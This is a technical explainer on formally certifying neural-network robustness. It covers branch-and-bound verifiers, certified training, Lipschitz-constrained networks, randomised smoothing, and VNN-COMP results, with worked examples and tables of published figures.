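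The amount of search also varies widely between images, which an average doesn't show. For the network with two layers of 200 neurons, the solver explored no nodes for the median image and at most three for 95% of images, but 103,481 for the hardest. On the network with 500 neurons, the solver reached its 20-minute limit so often that an incomplete verifier designed for this network certified 372 images that the solver left undecided. A complete verifier with a time limit can therefore fail to certify images that an incomplete one certifies.

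The choice of split affects how many branches the verifier creates. BaBSR estimates how much each possible split would raise the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. FSB takes the best few candidates, calculates bounds for each, and picks the one with the largest improvement. On the first CIFAR-10 network in the β-CROWN tests, FSB created 59% fewer branches than BaBSR and took almost half the time. On the deepest of the three networks, it created a fifth as many branches but saved 7% of the time.

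A verifier can also split the input ranges instead of the neurons. In the two-input network at r = 1, halving the range of x1 certifies the left half, with a bound of 1.17, but leaves the right half at −0.17. Halving the right half again gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1, so this tree also has five nodes. Halving x2 first is a poor choice because both halves stay at −0.17.

Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks. Halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image once would create 2^784 (about 10^236) boxes. According to the 2025 competition report, PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

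In a ReLU network, splitting neurons ends after a finite number of splits, since every neuron is linear after one split. Sigmoid and tanh remain curved on both sides of any split, so a verifier may have to divide the same neuron's range many times, and it may never finish if the smallest margin is exactly zero.

### Why adversarial examples are usually faster to find

One adversarial example is enough to disprove robustness, but a proof must cover every case, so many verifiers attack the network before attempting a proof. NNV, for example, runs the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs and starts its analysis only if none of them violates the property.

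Bounds can also guide the search for adversarial examples. In the two-input network at r = 1.3, the linear bound over the whole square is lowest where x1 = 1.3. Running the network at one such input, (1.3, 0), gives a margin of −0.1, so this input is an adversarial example and the verifier can stop before the first split. The proof by neuron splitting at r = 1 required checking three cases.

Reluplex's results at input 1 partly follow this pattern. It found adversarial examples at the three larger radii in 24 to 239 seconds. The proof at radius 0.025 took 609 seconds, but the proof at 0.01 took only 57. Its results for the broader ACAS Xu properties are less consistent. For one property, it found 35 violations in an average of 39 minutes each but completed the only proof in less than eight minutes. Another violation took 11 hours to find.

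Attacks are also less reliable when the nearest adversarial example is close to the edge of the neighbourhood. Tjeng and colleagues demonstrated this on an MNIST network trained for an L∞ radius of 0.4. The network misclassified 26.1% of unperturbed test images. PGD raised the error to 39.2%, but the complete search raised it to 49.0%. PGD therefore missed about 43% of the correctly classified images that had an adversarial example within the radius. For the images that PGD missed, a verifier may find the adversarial example only after much of the search that a proof would require.

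## Can certification be made cheap by changing the network or the guarantee?

The verifiers described so far take a network as given, and the amount of computation they need depends heavily on that network. If we can choose the network, we can train it so that simple bounds are enough to certify it, or build it from layers whose Lipschitz constants we know in advance. Randomised smoothing works with almost any network, but it certifies a different classifier built from that network, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

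### Training on a bound

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low score. For two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin in favour of the correct class. Certified training replaces m with a lower bound on the margin over the whole neighbourhood. Because the loss rises as the margin falls, the new loss is an upper bound on the true loss at every input in the neighbourhood, and reducing it improves that guarantee. Adversarial training instead uses the worst input that an attack finds, but the neighbourhood may contain a worse one.

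The bound usually comes from interval propagation. For the two-input network at r = 1, with A as the correct class, interval propagation gives a lower bound of −1.5 on the margin, which gives a loss of 1.70. The true smallest margin is 0.5, which would give a loss of 0.47. Training can close this gap by changing the weights until the interval bound is tight.

Training on the full neighbourhood from the start is unstable. Training therefore usually begins with the ordinary loss and then increases the radius gradually from zero (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). Many methods also keep some weight on the ordinary loss throughout.

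### Why loose bounds can train better than tight ones

According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading training methods have interval propagation at their core, although it is the loosest of the common bounds. Kaulen and colleagues call this perhaps surprising. It seems more natural to train with the tightest bound that is computationally practical. Small examples suggest two reasons why these methods use interval propagation instead.

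The first is that a loose bound pushes training more strongly toward a simple network. Suppose training can change one weight t in the two-input network, so that z1 = x1 + t·x2 and z2 = x1 − t·x2. The original network has t = 1.

| t | Interval bound at r = 1 | Linear bound | True smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The true smallest margin is the same in every row, so training on it would not change t. The linear bound improves as t shrinks, and the interval bound improves twice as fast. At t = 0, the interval bound is exact and certifies every radius below 1.25.

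The second reason is that some tighter bounds jump when a weight changes slightly, which is a problem because training follows gradients. Suppose the margin includes the term +ReLU(x + b), where x ranges from −1 to 1. CROWN's lower line has a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the line and the ReLU. If b rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the slope switches from 0 to 1, and the neuron's lower bound falls from 0 to −0.99. The interval bound stays at 0. These examples show how the effects arise, but not how much each contributes in a large network.

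Training for easier certification can also make the network less accurate. At t = 0, the simpler network ignores x2, so it assigns the input (0, 3) to class A, while the original network assigns it to class B. If B is correct, the simpler network misclassifies this input.

### How much accuracy certified training costs

Newer methods try to recover some of the lost accuracy by combining interval bounds with attacks. SABR runs an attack, places a small box around the adversarial example it finds, and propagates only that box. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted sum of the interval loss and the adversarial loss. SABR's training loss is not a valid bound for the full neighbourhood, but the certificates are still sound because a separate verifier checks the trained network.

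Kaulen and colleagues tuned these methods and two older ones on the same seven-layer convolutional architecture. CROWN-IBP, one of the older methods, uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. The table gives one of the better settings for each method on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed images.

| Training method | Clean, L∞ radius 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, L∞ radius 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
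|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 71.4% | 55.5% | 52.6% | 35.1% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% | 60.9% | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |

Ordinary training achieves a clean accuracy above 95% on this dataset, so even the most accurate network in the table makes at least three times as many errors as an ordinarily trained one. At the smaller radius, the newer methods improve both clean and certified accuracy. At the larger radius, they certify almost the same share of images as plain intervals do, and results can vary by about half a percentage point between training runs.

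These figures are probably too high. Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test set, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. For the smaller radius, when they chose settings on separate images, every method's trade-off between clean and certified accuracy got worse.

The newer methods also give up some of the speed that certified training was meant to provide. In a check with published settings at 2/255, linear bounds certified 53.2% of images for a network trained with intervals only, and attacks failed on 57.5%, leaving about 4% undecided. For MTL-IBP the figures were 50.1% and 68.8%, leaving almost 19% undecided. The certified accuracies in the table therefore come from α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that future work aim for networks that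 take little computation to verify.

### What interval-certifiable networks can represent

The loss of accuracy could be a failure of training or a limit on what any interval-certifiable network can do. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves an encouraging theorem. For any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network for which interval propagation finds the function's minimum and maximum to within δ on every box of inputs in the region.

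The theorem shows only that such a network exists. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extends it to other activation functions, but also proves that no efficient general method can construct these networks. Replacing intervals with another kind of bound doesn't avoid the problem.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that an exact version of the approximation theorem is impossible, even for three points on a line. Suppose the points −2, 0 and 2 have classes B, A and B, and each should keep its class at every distance below 1. The neighbourhoods then meet at −1 and 1. A suitable margin for A is

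m(x) = 1 − k·ReLU(x − 1 + 1/k) − k·ReLU(−x − 1 + 1/k),

where k is at least 1. This margin is positive between −1 and 1 and negative beyond them, so the network is correct everywhere except at the two meeting points, where the classes tie.

Interval propagation can't prove this. If x ranges from −a to a, at most one ReLU is on at a time, but the interval bounds allow both to reach their maximum at once. The method therefore certifies the middle point only for radii below 1 − 1/(2k). That limit is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.95 for k = 10, and it never reaches 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network of any shape can avoid such a failure.

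The two theorems are compatible because the first allows an error of δ. If the neighbourhoods leave a gap between classes, a small enough error doesn't matter, but the three-point theorem requires proofs right up to where the neighbourhoods meet.

With only one hidden layer, a gap between neighbourhoods isn't enough. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating classes, and require each to keep its class within a radius of α. A network with one hidden layer can do this, but if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up), interval propagation can't prove it for any such network. For α = 0.5, nine points are too many, even though the neighbourhoods are 1 apart. Each change of class needs neurons that bend the function up or down. Their effects partly cancel in the real output, but the widths of their intervals add up.

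The results of Mirman and colleagues do not fully explain why certified networks are so much less accurate than ordinary ones, although the researchers suggest that they do. When neighbourhoods of different classes are separated, a deeper interval-certifiable network always exists, so the accuracy lost on such data must have another cause, such as the difficulty of finding that network.

### Layers with a known Lipschitz constant

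Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius without bound propagation. For the two-input network at (0, 0), the product of the layers' L∞ constants, 4, gave a radius of 0.625, while the exact constant, 2, gave 1.25. A network designer can try to make the product equal the exact constant.

The same network shows how, if we measure distance in the L2 norm. The L2 constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector. The hidden layer, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), lengthens every vector by a factor of √2. The output weights contribute another factor of √2, so the product is 2. This is the network's exact L2 constant, and the certified radius of 1.25 equals the maximum safe radius.

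The product is exact here partly because the hidden matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so a multiple of one scales all vectors equally. Stacking layers with Lipschitz constants of at most 1 gives a 1-Lipschitz network, whose scores change by no more than the input does. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to impose this limit during training.

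- A penalty can push each weight matrix W towards orthogonality by adding the squared size of WᵀW − I to the loss, where I is the identity matrix. The result is only approximately orthogonal, so a certificate still needs a separate upper bound on the constant.
- A formula can turn free parameters into a suitable matrix. For two neurons, one free number a can specify a rotation by the angle a, which is orthogonal whatever value training gives to a. Larger matrices use the matrix exponential in the same way.
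- The training algorithm can move directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, so that no step leaves the permitted set.

If the constant L applies to the vector of class scores instead of the margin, the certified L2 radius is the margin divided by (√2·L). The factor √2 becomes 2 for the L∞ norm and 1 for the L1 norm.

A small Lipschitz constant still gives a small certified radius if the margin is small, so the training loss must also reward large margins. But a large margin doesn't guarantee any particular radius unless the constant is known. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image that an ordinary network classifies with a margin of 10.2, although a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.07 changes the decision. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies the same image to a radius of about 0.24.

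The limit also affects which functions a network can represent. For example, |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the usual ReLU formula, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has two layers with constants of √2, whose product is 2. Designers often use other activation functions for this reason. Brau and colleagues report a 2025 proof that ReLU networks under this limit can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output if each layer's input is also added to its output. Nobody has proved this for several outputs.

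Attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Like x², their output can change faster and faster as the input grows. Modified versions have finite constants, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Estimating the constant of an existing network

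If a network already exists, we can try to find a better upper bound than the product. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, do this one layer at a time for the L2 norm. The product keeps one number per layer, so it assumes that each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. ECLipsE instead passes on a matrix that records the effect in every direction:

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼·Λᵢ·Wᵢ·Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹·Wᵢᵀ·Λᵢ, starting from M₀ = I.

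Here Wᵢ is the layer's weight matrix and Λᵢ is a diagonal matrix that the algorithm can choose, as long as Mᵢ stays positive definite. The square of the final bound is the largest eigenvalue of W·M⁻¹·Wᵀ, where W is the last layer's weight matrix and M is the matrix passed to it.

The ReLU formula for |x| shows the benefit. Its first layer moves the two neurons' inputs in opposite directions, but its output responds most strongly when both neurons rise together. If Λ₁ is λ times the identity matrix, the bound is √(2/λ), and any λ below 2 is allowed. As λ approaches 2, the bound approaches the exact constant of 1, whereas the product of the layers' norms is 2. ECLipsE-Fast, a faster version, uses a fixed formula that sets λ to 1 here, giving a bound of about 1.41.

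An earlier method, LipSDP, solves one large problem for the whole network. With n hidden layers of m neurons, the computation it needs grows as n⁴m⁴, compared with n·m⁴ for ECLipsE and n·m³ for ECLipsE-Fast. On random networks with 50 layers, ECLipsE exceeded its 30-minute limit at 300 neurons per layer, but ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds at 1,000. On small MNIST networks with three layers, all these methods gave similar estimates, so the main benefit of the newer methods was speed.

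Even an exact Lipschitz constant reflects the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may be far from the input of interest. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) therefore bounds the constant within a chosen region, where it can use tighter limits on each neuron's slope. In the two-input network, the margin is flat within an L2 distance of about 0.7 from (−1, 0), so its local constant there is 0, compared with 2 over the whole input space.

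### The largest 1-Lipschitz networks

Until recently, most 1-Lipschitz networks were small because keeping large matrices orthogonal took a lot of computation. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one billion and two billion parameters. The largest earlier network in their ImageNet comparison had 86 million.

LipNeXt moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. The exact update requires a matrix exponential, but the steps are small enough that the first few terms of its series approximate it accurately. The errors build up slowly, so the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every pass through the data.

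LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of parts of the image data. Hu and colleagues proved that, if the image wraps around at its edges, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may reverse the sign of its values, so replacing it with shifts loses nothing that a distance-preserving single-channel convolution could provide.

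On ImageNet, the network with two billion parameters had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an L2 radius of 36/255. A separate version trained for a radius of 1 had a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius, where the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%. A radius of 36/255 is small. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, it allows each value to change by about 0.65 of a level if all change equally.

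Hu and colleagues conclude that larger networks will continue to bring improvements. In their tests on 400 ImageNet classes, the gains were clearer from width than from depth. Making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while going from 64 to 128 layers changed it from 26.9% to 26.8%.

Size alone didn't help on CIFAR-10 either, because the larger networks overfitted the small training set. With synthetic images added to the training data, a network with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255. Certifying an image takes only one run of the network, whatever the network's size.

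### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in its standard form in 2019, treats the network as a black box. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common class. The network is called the base classifier, and the whole procedure defines the smoothed classifier.

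Let pA be the probability that the base classifier returns the most common class for a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier keeps its decision at every L2 distance below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Since pB is at most 1 − pA, a simpler bound is R = σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). If σ = 0.5 and pA is at least 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the radius is about 1.16.

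A flat decision boundary shows where this number comes from. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on one side of the boundary, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the input. Moving the input that far toward the boundary makes the vote a tie. A curved boundary with the same pA can't change the vote at a shorter distance. As Brau and colleagues explain, this is also a Lipschitz certificate, because Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any base classifier. The network's depth and number of parameters don't appear in the formula.

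### How many samples a certificate needs

The exact value of pA is unknown, so a program estimates it by sampling. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses typical settings for an ImageNet network, with σ = 0.5. The first 100 samples identify the likely winning class, and another 10,000 give a lower bound on its probability, pA. The failure probability, which is the chance that this bound exceeds the true pA, is at most 0.001. To establish that pA is at least 0.99, about 9,930 of the 10,000 samples must be assigned to that class.

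The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all n votes agree, we can conclude only that pA is at least α^(1/n), with failure probability α. The table uses α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5.

| Samples, all for the same class | Lower bound on pA | Largest certified L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Using 100,000 samples instead of 10,000 takes ten times as much computation but raises the limit by only about 0.3. Adding more noise also raises the limit, but it makes the copies harder to classify.

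This takes a lot of computation when the network is large. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 108 GPU-seconds per image.

Smaller radii need far fewer samples. To certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, pA must be at least 0.841, and 40 unanimous votes are enough. A program can therefore stop early on easy images, but checking an ordinary bound after every vote would increase the chance of a false certification. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), recent methods solve this with confidence sequences, bounds that remain valid however often the program checks them.

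Other methods avoid most of the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses a linear approximation of the network near the input to calculate the effect of the noise, and reports that certification is almost ten times faster. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the votes, then calibrates that network's predictions once on known examples.

Some of these reductions in computation come from weakening the guarantee. The certificates in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that take less computation have a marginal guarantee, which limits the share of false certificates across inputs drawn from a distribution. With a limit of 1%, the certificates for one unusual kind of image could all be false if such images were rare enough. A marginal guarantee is therefore weaker than pointwise certification, even when its overall error rate is low.

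### A certificate for a different classifier

The certificate from randomised smoothing applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, not to the base classifier. Suppose a base classifier takes a single number as input and returns class B between 0.1 and 0.101 and class A everywhere else. At input 0 with σ = 0.5, fewer than one noisy copy in 1,000 falls in the class B strip. The exact formula therefore gives the smoothed classifier a certified radius of about 1.58, but the base classifier has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.1. Anyone who relies on the certificate must also use the majority vote for the prediction, which requires running the base classifier on noisy samples.

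The base classifier must also recognise noisy images, which usually requires training on them. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists earlier results for Laplace noise, which gives certificates in the L1 norm. On CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5, one method certified 60.4% of images with training on noisy images and 12.8% without it. Random guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time.

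Smoothing does not require a particular architecture, so it can certify classifiers that use attention layers, for which the other two approaches have few good tools. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) attributes smoothing's leading position in certification to this flexibility and its ability to handle large networks.

The table summarises the three approaches. Its clean accuracies don't rank them, because the networks were trained for different norms and radii.

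| Approach | Guarantee | Norm | Cost per input | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | Certain, for the trained network | L∞ in the tests above | About two runs with intervals; up to 1,000 seconds with the complete verifier | CIFAR-10: about 80% when trained for 2/255 and 54% for 8/255 (MTL-IBP) |
| 1-Lipschitz network | Certain, for the trained network | L2 in the tests above | One run | CIFAR-10: 85.0% with 256 million parameters; 92.7% with 512 million and synthetic images |
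| Randomised smoothing | Holds except with a chosen failure probability, for the smoothed classifier only | L2 with Gaussian noise, L1 with Laplace noise | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 runs | Depends on the noise level and on how well the base classifier handles noisy images |

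## Which networks can be certified today, and how long does it take?

Published running times are hard to compare because researchers test their verifiers on different networks, images, radii and computers. The best common test is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools themselves on rented cloud machines of equal cost.

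### How the competition works

An instance consists of one network, one property to prove or refute, and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with 100 images. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which can total at most six hours. This allows six instances of an hour each, or 100 of 3.6 minutes each. The competition therefore mostly measures what a verifier can do in minutes.

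Each team chooses one of three machines. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two have fewer processors but each have a GPU, with 16 or 24 GB of memory. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used the machine with the 24 GB GPU.

A correct proof or a valid counterexample scores 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. There is no bonus for speed. On a small 2025 benchmark of control systems, CORA answered 11 of 12 instances correctly and one incorrectly, and finished with −40 points. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, then add up the results.

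### The 2025 and 2026 rankings

The 2025 scores in the table are out of 1,600 for the main track and come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 places come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

| Tool | 2025 place | 2025 score | Instances credited in 2025 | 2026 place |
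|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 3 |
| CORA | 4 | 987.2 | 1,872 | 6 |
| NNV | 5 | 796.4 | 1,101 | 5 |
| nnenum | 6 | 740.3 | 1,596 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 593.3 | 1,439 | 12 |

α,β-CROWN decided 95% of the 2,699 instances in the 2025 main track. The 124 it left undecided all came from four image-classification benchmarks.

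Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second in 2026. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and combined most of the methods described in earlier sections. Another newcomer, SuperSimple, runs an attack and then tries linear bounds, without splitting into cases. It came ninth, two places ahead of nnenum, a complete verifier. But SuperSimple entered every benchmark and nnenum only 12, so the ranking partly reflects how many kinds of network a tool can read.

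### Results on the robustness benchmarks

The next table shows how α,β-CROWN performed in 2025 on the competition benchmarks that test whether a classification stays the same near a given input. It leaves out the many benchmarks that concern other properties, such as the stability of a controller.

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Neighbourhood | Time limit | Certified | Refuted | Undecided |
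|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Two residual networks, 17 and 19 convolutional layers | 2.5–3.8 million | – | 100 s | 50% | 14.5% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | Residual network, 17 convolutional layers | 3.6 million | – | 100 s | 68.5% | 19% | 12.5% |
| CORA benchmark | Seven layers of 250 ReLUs | 0.6–1.1 million | – | About 30 s | 12% | 73% | 15% |
| ViT | Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | L∞ radius 1/255 | 100 s | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
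| VGG16 | 16-layer ImageNet network | 138 million | One pixel up to the whole image | About 20 min | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Networks with weights of −1 or 1 | 0.9–1.8 million | L∞ radius 1 to 15 | 480 s | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| MetaRoom | Convolutional, 4 or 6 layers | 0.5–7.4 million | Pixel changes from a tiny camera movement | About 3.5 min | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| safeNLP | Two text classifiers, one hidden layer | 4,000 | Box of sentence embeddings | 20 s | 40% | 60% | 0% |

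The limits marked "about" are averages calculated from the 2026 time budgets for the same benchmarks. The 2025 competition report gives no radius for the first three rows, so readers can learn little from their percentages about how robust the networks are.

The percentages are shares of a deliberately difficult selection of images, so a result of 50% on CIFAR-100 is not a certified accuracy of 50% either. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks, removed the images that ordinary linear bounds could certify. For ViT, it also removed images for which a strong attack found an adversarial example.

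On CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 of 200 images as robust and scored higher than α,β-CROWN. However, the organisers counted 19 of these answers as wrong when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking other tools' counterexamples. NNV also includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so its total is not a reliable count of certificates.

### Inputs, radius and training matter more than size

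For VGG16, by far the largest network in the table, 17 of 18 instances were certified. Some of these instances allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons almost unaffected. The residual networks are far smaller, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the CIFAR-100 images undecided.

Networks with few inputs can be very large and still easy to verify. One benchmark consists of image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and three tools decided all 21 instances. The ACAS Xu networks also have five inputs. Reluplex took 110 hours in total to prove one property of these networks, but in 2025 three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. On the first instances in the results list, nnenum took less than two seconds and α,β-CROWN took about eight, including about six seconds of startup time.

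A large radius often makes a problem easy to refute rather than to certify, because adversarial examples are then common. The traffic-sign benchmark tests nine images at five radii each, and α,β-CROWN refuted 43 of the 45 instances, so it must have refuted at least seven of the nine images even at the smallest radius. MetaRoom, by contrast, allows camera movements of only around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, and almost every instance is robust.

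A deep network can be easier to certify than a shallower one. The residual networks have up to 19 convolutional layers, but they were trained with linear bounds, which makes a network easier to certify. The networks in the CORA benchmark have only seven layers of 250 neurons, and they include both ordinary and certified training. Six tools each certified between 19 and 22 of the benchmark's 180 instances. The tools differed far more in how many adversarial examples they found, from 4 for nnenum to 131 for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

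Another benchmark isolates the effect of unstable neurons. Its generator, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, if a stable neuron's output z lies between 1 and 3, we can replace it with

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which always equals z. Both new neurons are unstable. At z = 2, the linear upper bound on this expression is 2.5, whatever slope the verifier chooses for the lower line. The original neuron had no error at all. In 2025, α,β-CROWN decided 78% of the benchmark's 220 instances, PyRAT 35% and nnenum 11%. Since the benchmark starts from networks of varying difficulty, not all of the failures are due to the rewriting.

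### How long a full test set takes

Competition time limits are short, so Ladner and colleagues also report a much longer run on six networks trained with certified training. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. Each pair of rows compares a seven-layer convolutional network with a wider version.

| Images and L∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
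|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. Those runs alone took about 35 days of computing time and settled nothing.

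At a radius of 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but it may be more robust. If every image that timed out were robust, its true robust accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The verifier's speed therefore affects which network appears better.

The networks trained for the larger radius, 8/255, caused far fewer timeouts. Ladner and colleagues describe complete verification as a major bottleneck for certified training. The 2026 competition included a benchmark of 60 instances based on these six networks, with an average time limit of six minutes per instance.

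### The largest networks with certificates

LipNeXt, the two-billion-parameter network from the previous section, is the largest network with deterministic certificates in this comparison. Its method is incomplete, and its certificates cover an L2 radius of 36/255.

VGG16 is the largest network in the competition without a built-in Lipschitz constant. α,β-CROWN is complete for ReLU networks. Its 17 certificates for VGG16 cover neighbourhoods in which between one pixel and the whole image can change. Eighteen instances are too few to estimate what share of ImageNet photographs α,β-CROWN could certify.

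A larger input doesn't necessarily make a problem harder. A Collins Aerospace benchmark has 1.2 million input values, far more than VGG16. But it had only six instances in 2025, and α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each found counterexamples to all of them. This shows that the tools can refute robustness at that scale, but not that they can prove it.

### Spreading the work over several GPUs

Computing linear bounds takes a lot of GPU memory because the verifier has to store the network's weights, the coefficients it carries backwards through the layers, and, if it tunes them, the slopes of the lower lines. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) divided this data between two GPUs with two methods already used to train large models.

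Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the calculation across GPUs. The test network had 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, and more than a billion weights. Peak memory fell from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two. The test measured memory use at an L∞ radius of 0.01 and did not show that the network was robust.

The savings come with less precise bounds in deeper networks. The program uses interval propagation for some hidden neurons so that the GPUs don't have to communicate constantly. On an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons, the bounds matched those from a single GPU almost exactly. With six layers, they differed by up to 792. The bounds were still sound, but an error that large would prevent almost any certification.

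Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage. Each GPU keeps half of every layer's weights, fetches the other half just before using it, and deletes that fetched half afterwards. The calculation doesn't change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. On wide networks, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%.

Dividing the weights between GPUs doesn't help much with branch and bound, because the slopes take up most of the memory. The verifier keeps a separate set of slopes for each case it processes in parallel. For the six-layer MNIST network, the weights took 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. Dividing the weights saved no memory, and communication between the GPUs added about 4 MB.

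Vorobyov and Ilyushin used the second method to prove one property of the larger CIFAR-100 network from the competition. The verifier is complete, but it didn't need to split into cases because tuned linear bounds were enough for this proof. A single GPU proved the same property with slightly less memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also ran a small vision transformer through ten rounds of branch and bound and got the same bounds as on one GPU. They suggest dividing the slopes next.

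### Transformers

The products in a transformer's attention layers are harder to bound than ReLUs. Suppose x and y each range from −1 to 1. The best linear lower bounds on their product are

x·y ≥ x + y − 1 and x·y ≥ −x − y − 1.

If x and y are the same number, the product is x², which is never negative, but both lower bounds give −1 at x = 0. Splitting the range at zero reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.25. Each further halving divides the error by four, but as with sigmoid and tanh, it never reaches zero. Attention layers also use softmax, which divides exponentials by their sum and needs its own bounds.

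Certified transformers are small, as the ViT benchmark shows. One of its two networks has two layers and the other has three, and each has three attention heads, which are attention calculations that run in parallel. They classify CIFAR-10 images with about 60% accuracy. Their designers used fewer layers and heads and simpler normalisation than usual to make verification feasible.

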